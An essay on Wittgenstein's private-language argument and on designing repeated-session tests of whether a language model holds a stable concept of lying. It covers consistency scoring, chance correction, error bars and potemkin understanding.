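Even if a thinker keeps using a word, something has to make the later uses right or wrong, and evidence from patients can't settle what does. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a diarist who writes "S" whenever he has a certain sensation. Nobody else could understand the sign, so he can't define it in words. Instead, he concentrates on the sensation while writing and hopes that this fixes what "S" means. If he has a sensation some days later and writes "S" again, what would make this correct?

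On one reading, the problem is that the diarist may misremember the original sensation and has no way to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* calls this the orthodox interpretation and describes the dispute over it. Critics object that people can misremember public things too, so the argument would also rule out ordinary language. Defenders answer that other people can correct a mistake about a public object, whereas nobody can correct the diarist. In Anthony Kenny's version, the diarist might misremember the meaning of the sign "S" rather than the sensation. But people can know something even if they could have been wrong about it, so a fallible memory can still be knowledge.

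The encyclopedia defends a different reading, on which the diarist never gave "S" a meaning. A memory, accurate or not, must be of something that existed independently of it. Concentrating on a sensation and writing "S" doesn't establish which later sensations would count as the same. If the diarist now says that "S" means the kind of sensation he is having, whatever seems right to him will be right. If he says that it means what he named before, he assumes that he succeeded in naming something. Even a perfect memory wouldn't give "S" a meaning. Wittgenstein compares checking one memory against another to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true.

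Wittgenstein then imagines that the diarist finds, using an instrument, that his blood pressure has risen whenever he writes "S". The sign now has a use, and he can apply it wrongly. But its meaning has become public, something like "the sensation I get when my blood pressure rises", and it no longer matters whether the inner feeling is the same each time.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a standard needs a community. Those who hold the "community view" say it does. Their opponents can point to an imaginary Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth and invents signs for the plants and animals on his island. According to the encyclopedia, there is no reason in principle to deny that he has a standard, because he lives in a world that doesn't depend on his impressions. He can make mistakes, such as calling a new kind of bird by the sign for a familiar one.

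For a public word such as "lie", neither reading rules out possessing the concept without memory. If the problem is unreliable memory that nobody can check, it doesn't arise here because other people can check the model's verdict on Dora against the story and against its verdicts in other sessions. If the problem is the lack of a standard, English speakers' established use of "lie" supplies one, and the model's answer can be wrong by that standard whether or not the model recalls an earlier answer. Saul Kripke's more general doubt about whether any past use settles what a word means applies equally to people with excellent memories.

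The two readings differ on whether memory would help with a word that a model coins about itself. Suppose a tester asks a model to name an inner state it claims to be in, and it writes "vell". In a fresh session, the tester explains that the model once used this word and asks whether it is in that state now. If lost memory is the only obstacle, a saved record of what the model said could remove it. On the reading that the encyclopedia defends, the record would not help, because it would show only that the model had once written "vell", not what would make the word correct today.

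A tester could give the model's claims a standard of correctness by tying the word to something measurable. Suppose "vell" applies to a story when the model's verdicts on it are split across a hundred runs. The tester can then find that some of the model's claims are false. As with the blood pressure, though, the word now means something public. A pattern of correct claims would show that the model can predict when its answers will vary, but it wouldn't reveal a private concept.

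### The argument from correction

Memory might also matter because a person who follows a rule, rather than merely behaving regularly, can go wrong and accept correction. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) distinguishes *norm conformance*, which is doing what the rules of a language require, from *norm participation*, which is treating the rules as reasons that speakers can offer, ask for and challenge. If Sam calls an animal a tiger and Dora thinks it is a leopard, she can tell him that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots. He can accept this or ask who says so. Such exchanges are common. Schlangen cites one study in which about half of small children's attempts at speech led to a repair, and another in which speakers of various languages attempted a repair about every 1.4 minutes.

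One can turn this into an argument about sessions. Suppose a model calls Dora's true but misleading remark about Ben a lie, and a user explains why it isn't one. The model agrees and judges the next few cases correctly. In a new session it makes the original mistake again, because it no longer has the explanation. According to the argument, a speaker isn't following a rule at all if corrections never have a lasting effect on them.

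This is a stricter standard than we apply to people. A woman with severe amnesia may also forget by the afternoon that someone corrected her in the morning. Nobody would conclude that her other words mean nothing, since what she learned before her illness still guides her. The argument does show that such a speaker will improve slowly or not at all.

The usual reply is that training and the community of users supply the standard for correct use. Text by people who have spent their lives correcting one another shaped the model's weights, as did the developers' own corrections. Those weights carry over to every session, so some corrections do have a lasting effect. Users already know how to use "lie" and can spot a mistake even when the model can't remember making it before.

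Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, accepts a good deal of this but draws the opposite conclusion. Fenoglio argues that only human receivers enforce correctness, only people answer for what a model's output leads to, and the model takes on no commitments. On this view, having a place in the practice of giving and asking for reasons means being open to challenge and bearing the consequences, which is a social position and not an ability. Fenoglio therefore holds that no behavioural evidence could show that a model has such a place, although future institutions might conceivably give it one.

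The reply from training explains why an answer can be wrong, which is enough to make scoring possible, but it doesn't show that the model itself follows a rule. A pocket calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 is wrong by its users' standard, but few people would say that it has the concept of addition. A 2026 assistant does much more, since within a session it can give reasons and accept or dispute a correction. Schlangen's example of a language model was GPT-3, and he described the systems of 2022 as capable only of conforming to norms. Whether the newer behaviour amounts to participation depends on whether participation is something a speaker does, as much of Schlangen's discussion suggests, or a position that others grant, as Fenoglio holds. Persistent memory wouldn't settle that question, because a calculator that logged its errors would be no closer to having the concept of addition.

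### What does need memory

Speakers sometimes agree to give a word their own meaning. Dora and Sam, for example, might decide to call a lie about food a "crumb". Psychologists call such agreements conceptual pacts, and Schlangen mentions them as local norms that hold between the people who made them. Dora can't work out this meaning from ordinary English, so to understand "crumb" next week she has to remember the agreement. The tester would have to explain it again to a model in a new session.

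A choice that a model supposedly makes silently doesn't last even that long. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, asked models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. After an acknowledgement that the model had thought of one, they asked whether it was a particular number, such as 4. They ran 200 separate trials for each of the ten numbers, asking one question in each.

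If a model really settles on one number and answers honestly, it says "yes" to 4 exactly when it has chosen 4. The probability of a "yes" to each number is then the probability that the model chose it. Since it must choose exactly one, the ten probabilities have to sum to 1:

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

A model may prefer some numbers to others. If it chooses 7 in 60% of trials and 3 in 40%, the proportions still sum to 1.

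Of the 17 models, all from 2024 and 2025, seven never answered "yes" and so had a sum of 0. Several others came close to 0, including o4-mini at 0.03, although it reasons before answering. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64. Three models were near the target of 1 (0.98, 1.085 and 1.195), but this doesn't show that they had chosen a number. Huang and colleagues varied the range for the model that scored 1.085, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its sum was 2.18 for numbers up to 3, 1.6 for numbers up to 5, and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. If it had silently picked a number, the sum would have stayed near 1 for every range.

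Models said "yes" most often to 7, a number people also tend to pick. At a low temperature, the same version of GPT-4o said "yes" in about 90% of trials asking about 7, 8.5% of those asking about 6 and almost none of the others, so the rates summed to 0.985. A model that always said "yes" to 7 and "no" to the rest would pass perfectly without remembering a choice, because its weights would produce the same answer each time.

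Hangman makes the difficulty clearer because the host must keep a secret word over many turns while the player guesses letters. Suppose the player has found the pattern "_ a _ e", the remaining words include "cake" and "game", and the player guesses K. The host must fill in the letter if the word is "cake" and say there is no K if it is "game", but the conversation so far is the same in both cases. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turn this into a proof in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. A model that works only from the visible conversation has one set of probabilities for its next reply, which can't match two different required replies, so random sampling doesn't help. Models that reason before they answer might pick a word in their working text, but standard chat interfaces discard that text between turns.

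The proof assumes that the model could have chosen either word. A model whose weights made it choose "cake" in every game could work out the word again at each turn and never contradict itself, and the player still wouldn't know the word. So the proof rules out a secret word that varies from game to game, but not one that the weights fix in advance.

To test actual models, Baldelli and colleagues stopped each game partway through and copied the conversation into several branches. In one branch, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted all the letters so far. A consistent host would confirm only the word it revealed. A model fails if it confirms several words, denies the revealed word while confirming another, or denies them all. In a second task, the secret was an illness instead of a word, and the model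 played a patient whom a medical student was trying to diagnose.

Standard chat models failed regardless of size, and so did systems that could search stored notes about the conversation. The model stayed consistent when Baldelli and colleagues gave it a private notebook, where it could write down the secret without the player seeing it. The model updated the notebook on each turn, and the software put the notebook back into its context.

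A model can contradict itself within a session even when it has no secret to remember. In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, a model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o lasted 75 questions on average before its answers ruled out every object, and it finished 13.5% of games without a contradiction. When the experimenters named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and other properties, that rose to only 27.5%. The model had nothing left to remember in those games, so it must also have been making mistakes in the comparisons.

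None of these failures counts against a model's concept of a word, a number or an illness. A host who forgets that she chose "cake" still knows what a cake is. If training has put the concept of lying into the weights, it is available in every session. "Crumb" is available only while its definition is in the context, and a silent choice may leave no trace. Different answers in different sessions therefore don't necessarily conflict. If one session begins by defining a lie as any false statement, the model should call Dora's honest mistake a lie in that session but not in one without the definition.

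## How to build a test from separate sessions

To find out whether a model has one stable concept of lying, a tester can ask about the same stories in several ways, each time in a new session, and compare the answers. Suppose the tester writes 40 short stories, or *vignettes*, and asks about each in four formats, such as a yes-or-no question or a choice between lettered options. One vignette in one format is a *cell*. The tester runs every cell in ten new sessions, for a total of 40 × 4 × 10 = 1,600 sessions with one answer each.

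### Choosing the cases

The tester has to decide what counts as a lie before seeing any answers, or the marking may shift to fit what the model says. The working definition is sufficient here. It says that a liar disbelieves what she says and wants the hearer to believe it.

Hard cases need a separate list. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of cultural values in language models, describes an earlier collection of moral dilemmas split this way, with 687 scenarios on which people largely agreed about the better action and 680 on which they had no shared preference. For lying, the hard cases include a brazen denial that nobody will believe and a true statement that the speaker thinks is false. The tester can still ask about these cases, because comparing a model's answers with one another requires no answer key, but should keep the results out of the main score.

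Of the 40 clear vignettes, 20 should contain a lie and 20 should not. The 20 without a lie might consist of ten honest mistakes and ten true but misleading remarks. The stories should cover varied subjects, such as cake, exams, used cars and glorps, and each subject needs both lies and non-lies. If all the stories about used cars contained a lie, a model could classify them correctly from the subject alone. Length, tone and the usual signs of lying, such as a nervous speaker, should not predict which stories contain a lie either.

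### Varying the question

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the only way to rule out rival explanations of what a model does is to observe it in varied circumstances. They list four things to vary: the weights or standing instructions, the prompt, the tools the model can use, and the context. A test of one model's concept should change the prompt and keep the rest fixed, because a difference in answers is hard to interpret if several things changed at once.

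Four formats for the cake story could be:

- a direct question, "Did Dora lie to Sam?";
- a choice between two lettered options, "Yes, she lied" and "No, she didn't";
- an editing job, in which somebody has summarised the story as "Dora lied to Sam" and the model says whether the summary is accurate;
- a consequence, in which anyone in the family who lies has to do the washing-up, and the model says whether Dora has to do it.

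To answer the last question, the model has to judge Dora's statement, although the wording doesn't explicitly call for that. All four are yes-or-no questions, and "yes" always means that Dora lied.

Changing the format is different from changing the wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts rewordings as versions of one measurement only if the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring all stay the same. In the main test, the text in a cell should therefore be the same in all ten sessions, apart from the order of any options.

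A smaller, separate test can measure the effects of wording and role. The tester could take ten vignettes in one format, write three wordings of each, and ask the model to answer each wording as a friend, as a teacher and as a newspaper editor. With ten sessions for each combination, the test needs 10 × 3 × 3 × 10 = 900 sessions. The tester should choose the roles carefully. A model that answers as a lawyer, for example, may reasonably apply a legal standard, and its answers would then differ because the question has changed.

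Didenko and colleagues varied role and topic for twenty models, and also language and temperature for eleven of them. The models' order on the value scales stayed largely stable, although individual scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. The questions had no right answers, so the results provide little evidence about concepts. But the shifts are a reason not to average too early, because a single figure for all roles and formats may hide the differences the test was meant to find.

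Even small changes in wording can affect strong models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered questions from popular tests without changing the right answers. Across six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging change to spelling or spacing lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. The most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points. These are 2025 models, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so newer models that reason at length may do better. Picking the worst change in each group also makes the losses look larger. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't separate the effect of wording from chance, because they ran each version of a question only once. Running each cell ten times makes it possible to separate them.

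### Checking relations between answers

Software testers often lack a list of correct outputs, which they call the *oracle problem*. One way round it is *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as they should be. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that classifies the feeling in a text. Replacing a word with a synonym that carries the same feeling shouldn't change the classification. In the notation of Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, such a rule has the form

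R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are two inputs and f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the model's outputs. If the inputs are related in the first way, the outputs should be related in the second.

Two rules for lying follow from the working definition. If two stories differ only in whether Dora ate a cake or borrowed a bicycle, the model's verdict should stay the same. If one story is a lie and the other differs only in that Dora believed what she said, the verdict should change. A tester needs both kinds of rule, because a model that calls everything a lie breaks only rules of the second kind. Rules of the first kind also work for hard cases, since philosophers may disagree about whether a brazen denial is a lie, but they would agree that the answer doesn't depend on whether the denial was about a cake or a bicycle.

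The method produces many false alarms. Cho and colleagues applied 36 rules to three models from 2023 and 2024 in about 560,000 tests, and the models broke the rules 18% of the time on average. The researchers examined 937 of these violations by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. A program can cause a false alarm by swapping "told Sam that" for "admitted to Sam that", for example. The new version implies that Dora's statement was true, so a different verdict might be right.

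Somebody therefore has to read the rewritten stories. Romanou and colleagues accept a rewording if it leaves the correct answer unchanged and removes nothing a reader needs to find it. A language model checked samples of every type of change, and people checked the riskiest types. A set of 40 vignettes is small enough for people to read all the rewritten stories.

### What the missing memory gives the tester

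A person who takes the same test twice may remember her first answers and repeat them to seem consistent. She may also have thought a case over and changed her mind. The tester can wait a few weeks before repeating the test, but the person may still remember her answers, and her use of the word may really have changed by then. People also learn from the questions, as some students did when they learned a category of dot patterns from the test itself.

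A model without persistent memory starts all 1,600 sessions from the same weights, so it can't repeat an answer it remembers from an earlier session, and practice and boredom don't affect it.

This holds only if nothing else connects the sessions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions, with a separate API call and a new random seed for every run. The models could search a fixed set of documents but couldn't alter it. If earlier runs had been able to write to a shared database, later runs might have read those entries. A test about lying needs no tools, so the tester can leave them out.

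*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) mentions another risk, that the company running the model may change something during the test. If the tester ran the four formats one after another, such a change could look like an effect of the last format. Running the 1,600 sessions in random order spreads the effect of the change over all the formats.

### Why ten sessions are not ten witnesses

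Every session uses the same weights, so if training has left a model with the rule that any false statement is a lie, the rule will influence all 1,600 answers. Treating ten matching answers as independent confirmation is therefore like Wittgenstein's example of buying several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. Comparing sessions can reveal an error that occurred in one of them, but not an error that the shared weights produce in all of them.

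Repeats measure sampling noise. If the model answers "no" in nine sessions in a cell and "yes" in one, the "yes" was probably due to chance. This noise is often small. Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each, and about 80% of the time a model either passed all five runs on a problem or failed all five.

A model can also be wrong in nearly the same way every time. In Mehta's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions on 61% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 points, depending on the model, because a vote can't correct an error that most of the runs share.

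### Scoring self-agreement

Let C be the share of answer pairs that match. To measure agreement *within* formats, the tester pairs up the ten answers in each cell, which gives 45 pairs per cell and 7,200 in total. To measure agreement *across* formats, the tester pairs answers about the same vignette from different formats, which gives 600 pairs per vignette and 24,000 in total.

Some of these pairs would match even if the model were guessing. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, correct for this with

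chance-adjusted agreement = (C − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the agreement that guessing would produce. A result of 0 means no better than guessing, 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative result means that the answers conflict more often than guesses would. Mancoridis and Hitzig set p at 1/2 for yes-or-no judgements and at 1/5 for a question with five options. The correction makes different formats comparable. Raw agreement of 0.60 becomes 0.20 when there are two possible answers but 0.50 when there are five.

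Now suppose that two models take the test, and that each says "yes" about half the time. Model A's answers match in 98% of pairs within formats but only 70% across them. Model B's match in 90% within formats and 89% across them. With p at 1/2, model A scores 0.96 within formats and 0.40 across them:

(0.98 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.96 and (0.70 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.40

Model B scores 0.80 and 0.78. A tester who used only one format would conclude that A was the more consistent model.

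The drop from within-format to cross-format agreement has a simple meaning. Suppose a model says "yes" about a vignette with probability q₁ in one format and q₂ in another. Two sessions in the first format match with probability q₁² + (1 − q₁)², because both can say "yes" or both can say "no". The second format works the same way, and two sessions in different formats match with probability q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂). Subtracting this from the average for the two formats leaves

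agreement within − agreement across = (q₁ − q₂)²

So the drop measures how far the format moves the model's answers, with sampling noise removed. Model B's drop is 0.01, so its chance of saying "yes" typically differs by about 10 percentage points between formats. Model A's drop is 0.28, or about 53 points. Since A hardly ever varies within a format, most of its drop must come from reversed verdicts. The drop would be about this large if A reversed 23 of its 40 usual verdicts in the washing-up format and kept them in the other three.

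There is better evidence that Model B has one stable concept. It gives its less usual answer in about one session in twenty, but its usual verdict is nearly the same whether it is answering a question, editing a summary or assigning the washing-up. Somebody who has the concept of a lie can use it for all of these purposes. Model A is very predictable within each format, but its verdict changes between formats. It might apply the working definition when asked directly about lying, but treat every false statement as a lie when there is a penalty.

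A defender of model A could argue that the washing-up question is confusing, or that A sensibly thinks a family would punish a misleading remark too. Model B's results make the first explanation less likely, since B handled the same question well. The second is a reason to read A's explanations and check which verdicts changed. A may also have the concept but fail to use it in that one format, as McGinn's person with a headache fails to use hers. The low score shows that A doesn't answer by applying one rule everywhere, but it doesn't show which part of the process is responsible.

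### Models that say "yes" too often

A model that answered "yes" to every question would agree with itself perfectly. With p fixed at 1/2, it would score (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1, higher than both A and B, without distinguishing any lies from mistakes.

Less extreme cases are harder to spot. Suppose a model ignores the stories and says "yes" at random 95% of the time. Two of its answers match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so the formula gives it a score of 0.81, slightly higher than model B's.

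In all ten yes-or-no tests that Mancoridis and Hitzig used, "yes" counted as agreement, and they set p at 1/2 for each. Any general tendency to say "yes" would therefore have raised the scores. They call this tendency endorsement bias and say that further work needs to separate it from real consistency.

One remedy is to calculate p from the answers the model actually gives. If y is the share of "yes" answers in the whole test, two answers picked at random would match with probability

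p = y² + (1 − y)²

For the model that says "yes" 95% of the time, p is 0.905, the same as its raw agreement, so its adjusted score is 0. For the model that always says "yes", p is 1 and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. This is appropriate, because answers that are all "yes" give no evidence about which cases the model would exclude.

| Hypothetical model | Agreement within / across formats | Adjusted with p = 1/2 | Adjusted by answer frequencies |
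|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 / 0.70 | 0.96 / 0.40 | 0.96 / 0.40 |
| B | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.78 |
| Says "yes" at random 95% of the time | 0.905 / 0.905 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0 / 0 |
| Always says "yes" | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | undefined |

This correction works best when half the vignettes are lies. If 36 of the 40 were lies, a model that made no mistakes would say "yes" 90% of the time, and p would be 0.82. A model that said "yes" that often and had a raw agreement of 0.95 would score only 0.72, compared with 0.90 when p is 1/2. With 20 lies and 20 non-lies, a model that applies the concept correctly says "yes" half the time, so the two corrections give the same result.

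In a balanced test, a model that always says "yes" gets all 20 lies right and all 20 non-lies wrong, so the tester should report the two groups separately to expose this pattern. Asking some questions in reverse also helps, because a model that says "yes" both to "Did Dora lie?" and to "Was Dora's answer free of lies?" has contradicted itself.

### Agreeing with itself and being right

None of these corrections would catch a model that consistently used the wrong rule. Suppose a model calls every false statement a lie and everything else honest. If the speakers in all 20 lies said something false, the model gets those right, along with the ten misleading truths. It gets the ten honest mistakes wrong, so 75% of its answers are correct. Its self-agreement is perfect, even after the correction for answer frequencies, because it says "no" to some stories. The model has a stable concept of a false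 statement rather than of a lie.

The tester therefore needs a second score, which compares the answers with the key and so with the extension of "lie". The tester should report this score separately for each type of story, since an average of 75% could also come from a model that made scattered errors across all types. High self-agreement does not guarantee high accuracy, although on yes-or-no questions a model that is right 95% of the time must agree with itself at least 90% of the time within a format.

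Consistent answers are often correct. In Mehta's experiment, the models were right on 82% to 87% of questions when the ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and on 41% to 65% when they followed four or more. Much of this was because easy questions produce answers that are both consistent and correct. Once Mehta allowed for difficulty, the relationship remained fairly strong only for Gemini 3 Pro. It was weak for GPT-5 and Llama and absent for Claude. A tester who has an answer key should use it rather than infer correctness from consistency.

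### How certain the scores are

The 1,600 answers concern only 40 stories. If a model misunderstands one story, it may get all 40 answers about it wrong, so those answers are not 40 separate pieces of evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were independent.

How much this matters depends on how similar the answers about one vignette are. If ρ measures that similarity, from 0 for unrelated answers to 1 for identical ones, pooling understates the variance of the score by a factor of

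1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per vignette. With 40 answers each and ρ at 0.5, the factor is 20.5, so the 1,600 answers carry about as much information as 78 independent ones. Suppose that 80% of the answers are correct. Pooling would give a 95% confidence interval of 78% to 82%, whereas the honest interval is about 71% to 89%.

Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their programming test. Their pooled intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for the fixed set of 99 problems. The right interval depends on what the tester wants to know. Somebody who claims that a model has the concept of a lie means that it will handle stories it hasn't seen, so they need the wider interval that applies to new items.

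To see how much the scores vary, the tester can draw 40 vignettes at random from the original 40, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers about each one together, then recalculate the scores, and repeat the whole process a few thousand times. Vignettes that are versions of the same scene, such as Dora's lie and Dora's mistake about one cake, should also stay together, which leaves fewer independent units.

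Forty is on the low side. Didenko and colleagues cite a common minimum of about 50 groups for one standard way of handling grouped data. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual error bars, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. For grouped questions, it favours a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

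More repeats won't help much. Zhou and colleagues write the variance of an average score over N questions with R runs each as

variance = (σ_b² + μ_w / R) / N

where σ_b² is how much the questions differ from one another and μ_w is the average noise between runs. Increasing R shrinks only the second term. For their typical model, an unlimited number of runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by at most 14% compared with a single run. They tested only programming, at one low temperature, and a test with more borderline cases would gain more from repeats. Still, a tester who can afford another 1,600 sessions should usually write 40 new vignettes.

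The tester still needs some repeats, because one session per cell isn't enough to measure agreement within a format. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough to estimate the noise across a whole test. Ten runs also give a rough idea of individual cells, which helps when the tester wants to see where a model's verdicts changed.

### Settings to fix and failures to count

The tester should record the exact model version and the test dates, and use the same standing instructions and reasoning setting throughout. If the test runs in a consumer product, memory has to be off in every session.

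*Option order* matters for the lettered format. Didenko and colleagues report a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-30B, an older model, answered 1,000 questions on which each letter was correct equally often. It chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Much of the bias came from the letters rather than their positions, and telling models that the options were in random order didn't remove it. The tester can put "Yes, she lied" first in five of the ten sessions and second in the other five, so that a preference for one letter lowers self-agreement in that format instead of looking like a steady verdict.

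Miller advises against lowering the *temperature* to make answers more uniform, unless the low temperature is itself the subject of the test. In the earlier example, the model said "No" 88% of the time with one wording of the cake story and 60% with another. At a temperature of zero, it would choose the likelier answer each time and say "No" to both, so a real effect of the wording would disappear. A slightly different wording might have lowered the 60% to 45%, and the model would then have said "Yes" every time. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs. Didenko and colleagues report a test in which 1,000 runs of one large model at that setting produced 80 different texts. Some models don't allow a choice of temperature, as Zhou and colleagues found with o4-mini. It is best to keep one setting, report it, and repeat part of the test at another.

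*Failures to follow instructions* can look like failures of understanding. A model may refuse, write "It depends" or give an explanation without a verdict. Didenko and colleagues mention a small check in which GPT-4 took no side in five of six free-text answers to questions that normally forced a choice. The tester should count such replies in each format and calculate the scores twice, once without them and once treating them as mismatches.

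Mancoridis and Hitzig checked 200 outputs from their tests with another language model, which flagged 37 for not following the required form. The researchers read ten of the flagged outputs and ten of the others, and all 20 had followed the instructions. An automatic checker can therefore be too strict, though 20 outputs are too few to show that real failures were rare.

They also left out multiple-choice questions that a model had got wrong in their original form, which happened 13% of the time. This made sense because they wanted to know whether models that could answer a question answered it consistently. In a test of whether a model has the concept of a lie, the same rule would remove some of the most important evidence.

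### Giving people the same stories

People should judge the vignettes too. If many of them think that Dora lied in a story that the key lists as an honest mistake, the story is probably unclear and should be moved to the hard cases or dropped. The human results also provide a baseline for the model's scores, because nobody should expect a model to reach 1 on stories that people find confusing.

People can't take part in fresh sessions, since they would remember the first format when they saw the second. The tester can avoid this by showing each person a vignette only once, in a random format, and can limit how much people learn from the test by giving each person only a few vignettes.

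The comparison across formats still works with people. Let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people who say "yes" about a vignette in two formats. Two people who see the same format will give the same answer more often than two who see different formats, and the average difference is again (q₁ − q₂)². Ordinary disagreement between people lowers both rates of agreement equally, so it cancels out. If the human drop is close to 0, people understand the question the same way in both formats, and model A's drop of 0.28 is specific to the model. If people also show a drop of 0.28 on the same vignettes, the washing-up format has probably changed the question for everyone.

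## Explaining a concept and applying it

All four formats for the cake story make the model apply the concept of a lie. A tester could also open a new session, ask what a lie is, and compare the model's definition with its verdicts. A language model can define a concept well and then misapply it, though teachers often take a good definition as a sign that a student understands.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme, the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem with the end of the third line missing. The first line ended in "out", and GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When asked, it said that the two words don't rhyme. A person who knew all this would be very unlikely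 to choose "soft". The researchers call this pattern *potemkin understanding*, after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

### Keystones and potemkins

An exam can test understanding with only a few questions, although a concept may have countless instances. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one example is enough to reveal the mistake.

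Their formal version starts with X, the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible examples and possible definitions. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

that labels each string valid (1) or invalid (0). One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l is the set that language models can have. A *keystone* S is a minimal set of strings for which

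if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who misunderstands the concept cannot get the whole keystone right, but if any string were removed, a person could get the rest right and still misunderstand the concept. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets the whole keystone right but its interpretation still differs from f\*. Each string it gets wrong is a *potemkin*.

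Suppose, for simplicity, that people can interpret "lie" in only three ways, and that a model has a fourth.

| Interpretation | Dora's honest mistake | Her remark about Ben | A lie about a used car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any false statement is a lie | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any deception is a lie | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only lies about food count (imagined model) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mistake and the remark together form a keystone for people, because a person with either of the two human misunderstandings would get one of them wrong. The imagined model gets both right, so an examiner would conclude that it understands lying, but its wrong answer about the used car is a potemkin.

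Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams written for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. Their formal result is that keystones work if F_l = F_h, but the two sets don't have to match. A keystone would also work if every misunderstanding a model can have led to at least one wrong answer on it. However, nobody has a list of those misunderstandings. If a model could have any interpretation at all, no finite exam would be enough, because any finite set of answers fits more than one rule.

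A model that gets 95% on a sample of exam questions should get about 95% on further questions of the same kind, but it may not be able to do other things that a student with that mark could.

The formalism needs an adjustment for models that sample their answers. A function gives one output for each string, but a model may call the same story a lie in 12 of 100 sessions. A tester could run repeated sessions and treat the most common answer as the model's interpretation.

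### The benchmark of 32 concepts

The researchers tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Each model first defined each concept. The researchers marked the 224 definitions themselves and found 94.2% correct. They then measured how well the models used the concepts they had defined correctly, in three tasks:

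- *Classification* asks whether an example is an instance of the concept. The examples included recent competition poems, games written by economics students, and Reddit posts in which psychologists had looked for biases.
- *Generation* asks for a new instance that meets certain constraints. A model might have to produce an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
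- *Editing* asks for a change that turns an example into an instance, or into a non-instance, such as filling a gap in a haiku.

The *potemkin rate* is based on the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. Overall it was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The conference version prints 0.44 for classification, but the rates for the seven models in the same table average 0.55.)

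The three figures are not directly comparable. A model that guesses gets half of the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues rescale the errors on that task:

potemkin rate = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − 1/2) = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

On this scale, 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing, which reverses the earlier chance adjustment. A classification rate of 0.55 therefore means wrong answers on about 28% of the questions.

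The generation and editing rates are already the share of wrong answers, so they should not be halved. Guessing hardly ever produces a valid haiku, so the researchers had no reason to double these rates, and the published results confirm that they didn't. Gemini 2.0 has a generation rate of 1.00 for game theory, with a standard error of 0.00. If that rate had been doubled, half of the model's answers would have been right, and the standard error would be well above 0. The models therefore failed about 40% of the generation and editing questions. Classification had the smallest share of wrong answers, although its rate is the highest after the correction for guessing.

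Averaging the seven models' results gives the following shares of wrong answers, with the doubling removed:

| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

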